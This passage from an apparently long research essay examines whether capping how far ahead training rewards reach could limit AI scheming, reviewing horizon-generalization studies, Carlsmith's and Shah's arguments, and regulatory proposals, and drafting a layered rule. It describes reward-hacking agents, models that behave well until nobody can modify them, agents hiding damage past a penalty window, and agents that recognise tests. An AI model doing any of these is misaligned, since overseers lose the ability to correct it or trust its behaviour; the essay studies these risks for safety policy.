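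Less accurate overseers can instead fail to teach the agent the intended behavior. Heath replaced the calculated approval in the camera task with two simple learned models, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting cheating. The best run had no cheating, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so these results don't show whether the agent was unwilling to cheat or unable to.

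Chen and colleagues found that step-level feedback has become central to training agents for long tasks, because a single reward at the end gives the algorithm less information about each step as runs get longer. Rewarding each step doesn't make the training myopic if the algorithm adds up the step rewards over the rest of the run, as it usually does. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes this arrangement and proves that the step rewards preserve the best behavior for the final outcome only if every action that maximizes their total also maximizes the outcome. A developer who meets that condition has rewarded each step and kept the full horizon. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan experiments also had step-level rewards, and they still learned the tricks.

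### Carlsmith's perfect predictor

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes a model that acts at time 1 and whose action will yield some number of gold coins at time 5. In ordinary training, the developer waits, counts the coins and updates the model at time 6. Alternatively, a person could predict the number at time 2, and the developer could use that prediction to update the model at time 3. If the prediction is always right, the two updates are identical, even though the one at time 3 happens before the action yields any coins.

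Carlsmith counts only consequences that have actually occurred and then influenced the update through ordinary cause and effect. The predicted coins therefore fall outside the incentivized episode, although it would seem natural to say that the episode runs to time 5 in both cases. He offers this more as a choice of definition than as an argument, noting that the alternative is philosophically fraught. He also warns that prediction is one way developers could end up training long-horizon optimizers with short episodes.

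A developer who wants a model to maximize a company's profit over a year can't wait out thousands of year-long episodes, but can reward the model today for actions that seem likely to raise profit. Carlsmith points out that how far ahead the model learns to look is then limited by how far ahead the evaluator looks, not by the length of the episode. The model might learn to care about profit, or only about pleasing the evaluator.

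Similarly, when a company trains a chatbot to be harmless, the episodes are short conversations, but the company wants the model to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody would set it off for a decade. Carlsmith uses this example to show that current alignment work may itself push models toward goals that extend beyond the episode.

### Should a cap cover predictions?

The case for capping only observed outcomes is that any foresight beyond them comes from the overseer, so the model has no incentive to find a strategy that works for reasons the overseer can't follow. Mistakes should also be less severe. If the model learns to persuade its overseer to approve bad plans, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which is better than plans optimized for a takeover. A cap on predictions would also be nearly unworkable, because nobody can measure how many years ahead a rater was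 thinking, and a one-day limit on foresight would forbid teaching a model to refuse the bomb request.

One reason for the limit to cover predictions too is that the model may adopt the long-term goal, whoever did the forecasting. Training that constantly rewards attention to next year's profit could give a model the habits of thought needed for scheming. Predictions are also less detailed than results. An evaluator might correctly predict that a model's actions will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm to everyone else, while a developer who waited three years would see both. The evaluator could therefore reward a different long-term goal from the one intended.

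Capping observed outcomes seems the better choice, but only if "observed" is defined broadly. A frozen model's decision on a loan summary should count toward the reach because the summary caused it, even if it happened in a rehearsal. A value estimate built from the agent's past rewards should also count, because it is derived from observed outcomes. An overseer's own opinion of the bomb request should not count.

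The hard case is a very accurate forecasting model that never saw the agent's results. A cap based on observed outcomes would not cover its scores, yet the updates would be almost the same as if the developer had waited a year for the actual results. Human overseers are far less accurate, so this gap matters little when people do the scoring. It would matter much more if developers handed the scoring to AI forecasters whose reasoning people can't check, and it would then be sensible to treat a forecast of next year's profit as if it were the actual profit.

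## Do models trained over short horizons plan only over short horizons?

A horizon cap limits what training rewards, and its supporters hope that the finished model will plan over a similarly short period. The model might still be able to manage tasks much longer than any it trained on, and it might come to care about events that its training never rewarded. Researchers have run experiments on whether models can handle longer tasks, but claims about their goals still rest mostly on argument.

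### Skill on longer tasks

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that share the same rules and kind of reasoning and differ only in how many actions they require. They used Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a particular one. Extra length alone made reinforcement learning unstable, because fewer runs succeeded and it was harder to tell which decision had caused a failure.

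Kim and colleagues shortened the horizon in two ways. They let the model combine actions, for example by filling in several Sudoku cells in one turn, and they divided tasks into subgoals, such as completing one 3-by-3 block. Both changes made training more stable. Models trained over these shorter horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks without further training, which the researchers call horizon generalization. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automated summary of the study, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells still had high success rates on puzzles with 45.

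The likely explanation is accuracy per step. If a model fills in each cell correctly 95% of the time and one error ruins the puzzle, it solves 28% of puzzles with 25 empty cells and 10% of puzzles with 45. At 99.9% accuracy, it solves 98% and 96%. Stable training on shorter puzzles can therefore raise accuracy enough that extra length barely lowers the share of puzzles solved.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a more general way that an agent trained to reach nearby goals could also reach distant ones. Suppose the agent picks the same actions when heading for a distant goal as when heading for a waypoint on the way there. Once it has learned to reach nearby goals, it should also reach arbitrarily distant ones, because it can treat a long trip as a series of short ones. The paper includes a proof that this is possible under some assumptions.

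Neither explanation requires the model to look further ahead than it did in training. A correct digit in a Sudoku is correct whatever the model does next, so a puzzle with 45 empty cells takes more steps but doesn't require a longer plan. A model could work through a very long job and still choose each action for its near-term result. Supporters of a cap should mostly welcome this, because a cap might then reduce useful ability less than people fear. But limiting the length of training tasks would not reliably limit the length of tasks the finished model can do.

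This carry-over has limits. WisPaper reports that the models struggled with puzzles that needed a solving technique they had not met in training. The theory in *h1* assumes a stricter limit, that training below a given depth can't improve the skill specific to that depth, although it does raise the chance of reaching that depth without a mistake. The results on Sudoku suggest that this simplifying assumption doesn't hold equally well for every task.

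### When four steps did not carry over to eight

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, found much worse transfer. Their models processed tables with tools that sort or filter rows and select or recalculate columns. Each task took 4, 8 or 16 operations, and later operations used the results of earlier ones. At each step, the model saw every table produced so far and had to choose the correct operation from two options and write the command for it. It could issue up to twice as many commands as the task needed, which left room to recover from mistakes.

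These are the numbers of tasks, out of 20, that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters completed:

| Training | 4 operations | 8 operations | 16 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| On 4-operation tasks | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| On tasks of the same length as the test | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The poor results on longer tasks in the middle row apparently had more to do with the growing pile of tables than with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues also tested the model trained on four operations in a "compact" view, which still listed every table by name but showed only the contents that the next operation needed. With no further training, the model completed all 20 of the eight-operation tasks and 18 of the 20 sixteen-operation tasks. On the longest tasks, its choices after the fourth operation were right 50.4% of the time in the full view, about what guessing would give,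 and 98.3% of the time in the compact view.

Part of the improvement came from a hint, since the compact view reveals which table to use. When the researchers stated the same hint in words and left all the tables visible, the model improved but still did worse than with the compact view. They also produced the failure without changing the length. In each of three training runs, a model trained on 16-operation tasks in the compact view completed all 50 new tasks in that view and none of the 50 in the full view.

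The study can show that a model may fail at longer tasks simply because the input looks unfamiliar. All of the training was supervised, though. The model learned from the correct command at each step and never received a reward for finishing a task. We therefore can't learn from this study how reinforcement learning assigns credit over long runs, or whether a shorter reward horizon shortens a model's planning.

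That kind of failure is weak protection, because anyone who runs the model can change what the software displays. The failure may also disappear as models grow. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and no training on these tasks completed 16 of the 20 longest in the full view.

### Limits that changed how long agents kept going

A model that can finish a long task may still stop early. Two studies changed a training limit and measured how persistent the resulting agents were.

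Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, used reinforcement learning to train web-browsing agents. Their limit was on the number of environment steps, such as clicking a link, typing or running a search. Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, attempted each task, and a larger model judged whether it had succeeded. The algorithm then raised the probability of every action in the successful attempts and discarded the other attempts.

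One version of the agent could take up to 10 steps per attempt in training and another up to 30. For a third version, the researchers raised the limit from 10 to 30 as training went on. *Zero Intervention, Short Thinking, and More Actions*, a blog post by one of the researchers, explains that in testing they always allowed far more steps, so that each agent decided for itself when to stop. These are the percentages of tasks completed on two sets of web tasks:

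| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| 30 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

The 10-step agent took fewer steps as training continued, and it often ended runs as complete when the task was unfinished. According to the blog post, few hard tasks can be completed within ten steps, so most of the successful attempts came from easy tasks, and the agent learned to stop too readily. The 30-step agent began to browse aimlessly, because its successful attempts contained many useless steps and the algorithm reinforced those along with the useful ones.

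The version with the rising limit is the most informative for a horizon cap. At first, its runs also got shorter, and it less often returned to earlier pages and started new searches. Once the limit reached 30, its runs got longer and it did both more often. In one task, the agent had to find the baking temperature for an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, it kept retrying the first recipe it found. Later, it gave up on a recipe it could not open properly, tried another that listed no temperature, and went back to the list to find one that met every condition.

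Going back to the list uses a step now to get a better answer later. This resembles the trades a cap is meant to discourage, and the agent learned to make it more often after the training limit left more room for it to help. That is some evidence that a short training horizon weakens behavior whose benefits come late. It is not conclusive, because a tighter limit also changed which tasks the agent could learn from, and because the benefit was only a correct answer to the current question.

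Developers still raise the limit during training. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes research agents whose limit grows to 75 rounds of tool use, because a model that hasn't yet learned to search well wastes most of a long run. So the limit at the start of training is poor evidence of the horizon at the end.

The second study, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied a limit on tokens and involved no reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters imitated recordings of DeepSeek-V3.2 working at a command line. The researchers cut off each recording after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They then gave each model eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench:

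| Tokens kept | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from a failure | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 26 |

The model trained on the shortest recordings tended to quit too early. Longer recordings include more of the work that comes late in a task, such as fixing a failed command or changing strategy. Most of the extra successes came from runs where the agent recovered from a failure. When recordings went from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, successful runs grew from an average of 10.8 rounds to 12.7 but did not become more common. The researchers interpret this as the model persisting too long, although the difference is modest.

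Training used no reward at any cutoff, so it gave the model no incentive to plan for later rewards, yet the model's persistence still changed. A cap that applied only to reinforcement learning would not limit this influence.

### What a reward-seeking model would want

Ajeya Cotra and Carlsmith have argued that inaccurate feedback could accidentally train AI systems to deceive people. Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that this could happen quite easily, but disagrees with them about what would follow. Shah expects a model trained over a week or a month to cheat for a high score within that period, not to seize power, because taking over the world is a useful step only towards much more ambitious and longer-term goals.

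Shah considers it plausible enough that deception learned on short tasks would generalize to long ones to justify a lot of work on prevention, but does not expect it by default. This optimism depends on the model's goals covering roughly the same period over which training rewarded it. It depends little on the good behavior of current models, because the original worry was about systems whose reasoning people can no longer follow.

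Carlsmith had questioned that match in 2023. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect gold coins in separate episodes. The goals "get coins in this episode" and "get coins over all time" produce the same behavior unless the model sees a chance to give up coins in this episode for more in later ones. A model that doesn't know other episodes exist never sees that chance, so both goals earn the same reward and training doesn't favor the limited one. If a model with the unlimited goal later comes to understand that it is in training, it could conclude that the best way to get coins over all time is to behave well until nobody can modify it.

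Carlsmith thinks goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem might want the problem solved, and might still want that after the five minutes are up.

Training does push against long-term goals when pursuing them lowers the model's reward. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century would score badly. Developers can also set up such choices deliberately. For example, they could offer the coin collector 50 coins after the episode if it gives up 10 now. Training would then make the model less likely to accept. But this method becomes unreliable once the model understands its situation, because a model with a long-term goal might refuse the offer to protect that goal.

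Human evolution offers a loose parallel. Evolution gave people a mix of impulses and rules of thumb, with no single clear goal. Some people reflected on these and decided that they really wanted to improve the very distant future. A model with vague impulses towards collecting coins might similarly reflect and decide that it wants coins over all time. Carlsmith is sceptical of using this parallel to predict what AI systems will do. Many people do difficult work without ever reflecting like this, and many who do reflect choose short-term goals.

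Carlsmith also considers whether training could lengthen a goal directly. Suppose a model understands its situation and is curious in a way that slightly lowers its score. Training could replace the curiosity with something better rewarded, or stretch it into a long-term goal, which would give the model a reason to score well so that it can learn more later. But training changes a model in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and stretching the curiosity slightly probably wouldn't be enough to make the model start scheming. Carlsmith therefore doubts this route, but he doesn't rule it out, since training often finds paths that people did not expect.

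The disagreement depends largely on what goal the model acquires in training. If the goal is a high score, it would naturally extend only to the end of scoring, and Shah's prediction seems the better one. A goal of getting the coins or solving the problem has no such built-in limit. Carlsmith shows how a goal of this second kind could survive training, but his argument gives little indication of how often that would happen. In *Scheming AIs*, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, if developers trained it by standard methods on varied long-horizon tasks. He suggested that shorter tasks might lower the risk.

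Nobody seems to have directly measured how far ahead reward-seeking language models plan. A developer could train copies of one model with rewards that reach an hour, a day and a week ahead, then offer each copy trades whose benefits arrive after longer and longer delays. If Shah is right, each copy should start refusing when the delay reaches about the length of its training horizon. A refusal would be hard to interpret, because the model might have missed the benefit, as models often did in the 90-day wholesaler simulation, or might be concealing how far ahead it plans.

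### Which unit the model learns

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode in calendar time, but he notes that a model may track something else during training, such as simulated steps or tokens. A personal assistant that always has a budget of 100 clicks might learn to finish within 100 clicks. If each click takes three seconds in training, the budget lasts five minutes. If the trained model has to wait a day for a reply after each click, the same budget lasts more than three months. The model could then make plans that run for months, although training never rewarded results that came more than five minutes after an action. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because a limit learned in steps may not limit the model to any fixed amount of calendar time.

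A cap on consequence reach controls which events training rewards, but the habits a model learns may depend on the number of steps it takes, which complicates the case for consequence reach. The web agents are consistent with this, since a limit on steps changed how many they chose to take. But they all trained on ordinary websites, so the study can't show whether they learned to stop after a number of steps or after an amount of time.

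Tokens appear to be a worse measure of persistence than steps. The web agent with the rising limit wrote less reasoning before each step as it learned to take more steps, so a token count would have understated how much more persistent it had become.

None of these experiments varied the delay before a reward while holding the number of steps fixed. An experiment could do this with a simulated business, where two copies of a model take the same 20 actions for the same profit, but the profit arrives after a simulated day for one copy and a simulated year for the other. If the second copy then planned further ahead in a new setting, that would be good evidence that models learn from the delay itself. If both copies planned equally far ahead, a cap on consequence reach would still limit what training rewards, but developers would have less reason to expect it to shorten the finished model's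 plans.

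## How could a written rule define the capped horizon?

A rule would have to define "not too far ahead" in terms a developer could apply to a particular training run. Two published proposals nearly do this, although both apply more to the finished agent than to the rewards used to train it.

### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". The definition, as the host of a Center for AI Policy podcast read it to Cohen in September 2024, covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plans it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

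The definition gives no number or unit for "long", so a model that spends 20 minutes on a grant application and gets its reward six months later might or might not qualify. "Expects" is also hard to apply, because it concerns what happens inside the algorithm. Holtman's planner has a setting N that anyone could look up, but a language model doesn't. "Designed" depends on the developer's intentions. A developer who forgets to clear a memory folder hasn't designed anything, yet training may reward the same behavior as if the developer had left the folder there on purpose.

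Cohen and colleagues propose regulating only agents above some level of capability, so vagueness about "long" does less harm in their proposal than it would in a horizon cap with no capability test, which would depend entirely on the number it gave for "long". In the interview, Cohen suggested writing the definition into law alongside a list of dangerous capabilities and estimates of the resources and training needed to produce them. One crude proxy would be the number of operations used in training, whose exponent Cohen thought might be in the twenties or thirties. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt. Cohen doubted that anyone could draw a tight boundary and accepted that the rule would catch some harmless systems.

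### Limits on autonomous action

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposed limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. Designers can leave obviously dangerous actions out of an agent's repertoire, so each remaining action is harmless in normal conditions. But nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of such actions, chosen to work together, would be harmless.

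Osogami prefers this to limits on computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami accepts that training computation predicts the abilities of most existing language models fairly well. But reasoning agents gain much of their ability from computation while they run, and new methods can produce the same ability with less training. A limit on computation at run time would have other problems:

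- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with run-time computation than with training computation.
- Many people can run the same agent in parallel, which raises the chance that one copy finds a dangerous loophole.
- An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it's unclear where a run ends.
- An agent that keeps learning mixes training with use.

The last two would trouble a horizon cap as well, since they blur the end of an episode.

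Osogami would allow T actions once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. Taken literally, this rule would require 990 rounds of evidence to go from 10 actions to 1,000, or more than 80 years at a month per round. Osogami compares the rule to accepting models trained with 10²⁵ operations because those trained with 10²⁴ have proved safe. With tenfold jumps like that, going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take only two rounds. However, Osogami does want the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

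The count could include only actions with tangible outside effects, not tokens. If several agents worked together, the count would cover the whole graph of their actions, although Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the limit, how actions count towards it, and evidence that sequences shorter than the limit are safe.

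Like any step count, this is a weak definition of training horizon, because a single action, such as signing a ten-year lease, can have effects that last for years. It also restricts how the agent is used rather than how it is trained, so an agent that has to consult a person after every 50 actions might still have trained on rewards that arrived a year later. Cohen and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the evidence that Osogami asks for. They argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable long-term planner, because an agent that recognizes a test has every reason to behave well, as Cohen put it in the interview. Osogami acknowledges the same problem. A clean record at T − 1 actions is therefore least informative about capable long-term planners, which are the agents that matter most.

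*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests regulating a system's measured agency directly, as a property distinct from intelligence. That measurement too would describe the finished system, regardless of the rewards used to train it.

### Existing laws and policies

No law, treaty draft or company policy from 2025 or 2026 appears to limit training horizon. Most of the thresholds in such documents concern computation, money or capability.

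The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US bill that Digital Policy Alert lists as under deliberation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes reinforcement learning, but a developer could lengthen the delay before rewards from an hour to a year without changing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban systems based on what they can do, including any able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", however they were trained. A draft international agreement to halt work on superintelligence combines limits on training computation with chip tracking and restrictions on research.

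Anthropic's proposed federal framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also meet a financial test, according to The Decoder. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes a time-based rule inside Anthropic, a 14-day "speed limit" on AI building the next AI. That rule governs the pace of development, so Anthropic could comply with it while training a model on rewards that arrive years later.

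Anyone drafting a horizon cap would have little legal wording to borrow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign rules and company policies, found that governments still disagree on key definitions even in their existing rules.

### The four measures on five cases

Suppose a rule aims to stop training from rewarding effects more than a day away. To compare the measures, suppose the alternative limits are 80,000 tokens, 50 environment steps and a day of running time. The five cases are:

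- A model writes a 100,000-token proof in about half an hour, and a program grades it once.
- The agent emails the café owner in five tool calls, and a script checks for a booking a week later.
- A model runs a simulated business for 200 simulated days, using 2,000 messages over eight hours, and gets a reward for its final net worth.
- A research agent works for six hours and makes 150 tool calls. The software splits the run into four windows of 75,000 tokens that share one reward.
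- A model answers a user's question, and a judge immediately scores the reply for how much it will probably help the user over the next year.

A measure is "too lax" if it permits what the rule aims to stop, and "too strict" if it forbids what the rule has no reason to stop.

| Case | Aim | Tokens | Environment steps | Elapsed time | Consequence reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Permit | Forbids: too strict | Permits | Permits | Permits |
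| Email | Stop | Permits: too lax | Permits: too lax | Permits: too lax | Forbids |
| Simulated business | Stop | Forbids | Forbids | Permits: too lax | Forbids in simulated time; permits in real time: too lax |
| Split research task | Permit | Permits per window; forbids in total: too strict | Forbids: too strict | Permits | Permits |
| Chat reply | Permit | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |

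A different number would fix some of these mistakes. A limit of 200 steps would allow the research task. But a step limit would have to be below five to stop the email, which would rule out most tool use. A limit on running time would have to be under three minutes to stop it, which would rule out the proof.

Measuring the horizon in tokens or steps classifies the simulated business correctly only because this version involves so many messages. If the agent made one decision a week, it would cover the same 200 days in 29 steps, well under the step limit.

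Splitting the research task changes only the token result here, because the task's six hours are well within a day. If the aim were a two-hour cap, the task would exceed it, but a developer who restarted the clock with each window would report an hour and a half.

The aim for the chat reply is debatable. It follows from treating a judge's forecast differently from an observed result. That distinction seems right unless the judge is a highly accurate AI forecaster whose reasoning people can't check.

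### A layered definition

A rule built around consequence reach could read as follows:

1. A training update may credit an action only with events that happen within one day of it. The developer measures the day in real or simulated time, whichever gives the longer delay.
2. The developer may not add an estimate of reward from after that day if a model or formula learned the estimate from the results of actions.
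3. All activity that shares a reward, or that a value estimate links, counts as one run.
4. Before a new run, the developer resets everything the model could have changed that might affect a later reward. If a reset is impossible, the developer keeps each run's rewards out of the credit for other runs.
5. No more than a million tokens or 1,000 environment steps may share a reward.

Clause 1 forbids the email training and permits the proof. The day has to start when the model produces its output, because otherwise a model could write a program that waits three weeks before placing an order, and the developer could count the delay from the order.

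The rule also has to give later events no credit at all. If it exempted events whose discounted weight is below 1%, a large enough reward from one of them could still outweigh an immediate loss.

A rule that let later events lower an agent's credit but never raise it would probably backfire. A drafter might want such a rule because a hard one-day limit removes the penalty for harm that appears on day two. But if penalties counted for a month, an agent could score better by hiding the damage for a month, and training would reward long-range concealment.

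The "whichever is longer" wording is sometimes too strict. If an agent designs a molecule and a computer takes two days to simulate a microsecond of the molecule's behavior, clause 1 forbids rewarding the result, although nothing outside the computer changes in those two days. An exception for isolated computation would fix this if the agent couldn't affect anything else during the wait.

Without clause 2, a developer could stop every run after a day and add a value estimate for everything afterwards. The clause still permits value functions that predict only the reward left in an action's own day. For example, an estimate for the next six hours can use one hour of observed reward plus an estimate for the following five:

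V₆(s) = r + V₅(s′)

The same step gives V₅ from V₄, and so on down to V₀, which is zero. Unlike in an ordinary value function, the time remaining shrinks at each step, so reward from day two can't affect the estimate.

Clause 2 still allows an overseer's own approval, so a developer could use MONA and have a person mark down an action that seems likely to cause trouble next month.

Clause 3 prevents a developer from restarting any count at a summary, a pause or a change of model version. It needs one exception for isolated attempts that the algorithm compares only through a group average.

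Clause 4 draws on Boxed Myopic AI, a design Cohen described in the Center for AI Policy interview. The agent talks with a person in a sealed room. To leave, the person presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may understand how its words will affect the world outside, but those effects come too late to change its reward. If the door opened first, the agent could gain from persuading the person to do something outside that raised its score.

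Most products can't meet a strict reset requirement, because users remember what happened before the software was reset, as a café owner would remember earlier emails. The requirement would also forbid training on live users, even where each edit gets credit only for what happens in the next few hours. The second half of clause 4 permits such training but rules out arrangements that could reward an agent for what happens in other runs, such as a group average over eight agents writing to the same owner.

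Clause 5 is a backstop for mistakes in the other four. If the developer of the simulated business renamed each day a minute, 200 days would become three hours and 20 minutes, and the run would appear to comply with clause 1. The run's 2,000 messages would still exceed the step limit. The version with one decision a week would stay within that limit, so the rule should also define simulated time by what the events represent, so that the period covered by a month's rent counts as a month whatever the software calls it. The backstops are deliberately loose, and the six-hour research task, with 300,000 tokens and 150 steps, fits within both.

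### Choosing the number

One day is only an example. A limit of an hour would allow the proof and much of the training of reasoning models, but it would forbid the six-hour runs that *KLong* used to reproduce research papers. A limit of a day would allow nearly all the training with published durations and exclude most rewards that depend on how a real business fares. A limit of a week would also allow the email. No experiment has yet shown whether models trained on one-day rewards develop different goals from models trained on one-week rewards, so whoever sets the limit has to judge which tasks are worrying.

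The other way to choose the limit is to look at how long the worrying plans take to pay off. If they take three weeks, as with the supplier's account, any limit well below that removes the reward for them. This only works while such plans stay slow, and a faster agent might gain control of the account and profit from it in an afternoon.

Osogami would start with a low limit and extend it as evidence came in, perhaps from an hour to ten hours and then to about four days. Osogami would also set separate limits for different types of agent, which makes sense for training too. An agent that only runs experiments on an isolated computer could have a longer limit than one that writes to customers.

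Any initial cap will need revision. The House of Representatives bill requires officials to review its computation threshold at least every two years, publish their reasons, and give at least 180 days' notice of a change, but they can only raise the threshold. Officials would need to be able to lower a horizon cap as well as raise it, because the harm an agent can do in a day grows as agents improve. Two years may also be too long between reviews. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

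### Meeting the wording and defeating the purpose

A developer could avoid assigning rewards. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each run a shop for a year without any training. The developer keeps the recordings of the 50 most profitable runs and trains a new model to imitate them. This is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the runs kept and 0 for the rest, even though the software never assigns a reward. Shen and colleagues trained their web agents this way. The rule should therefore count any selection of training data by results, and any choice between versions of a model, as a training update.

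Cohen's exemption for imitation covers systems that imitate people, but a model could also imitate recordings of an AI trained on year-long rewards. Even if the recordings were unselected, the model could pick up that AI's long-range habits without any update that breaks the cap. A drafter could require that any AI a model imitates has itself complied with the cap, although that would exclude many older recordings of undocumented origin.

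A developer who rewards the means directly is harder to deal with. The shop's developer could drop profit altogether and score the agent each evening on cash in hand, new customers and supplier accounts under its control. Because these gains all happen within the day, the agent would need no foresight to earn reward for the accumulation that the cap was supposed to leave unrewarded. Clause 2 would apply if the developer had calculated the points from earlier agents' yearly profits, but the scheme would be legal if the developer had simply guessed them. Better wording about time can't fix this. The rule would need a separate limit on rewarding control over money, accounts or people, and it would be difficult to write one that still let a sales agent earn reward for sales.

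Forecasting leaves a similar gap. A developer could train a forecaster on the records of thousands of companies run by people, then use its predictions of next year's profit as daily rewards. Clause 2 covers this forecaster only if "the results of actions" includes the results of people's actions. But language models also learn from text that describes how people's decisions turned out, so under that broader reading the clause could also forbid the judge that scored the chat reply.

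The rule could exclude any judge that the developer trained or selected for its accuracy about events after the limit. That would rule out the business forecaster but not an ordinary chat judge. But it would again make the rule depend on the developer's purpose, as "designed" does in Cohen and colleagues' definition.
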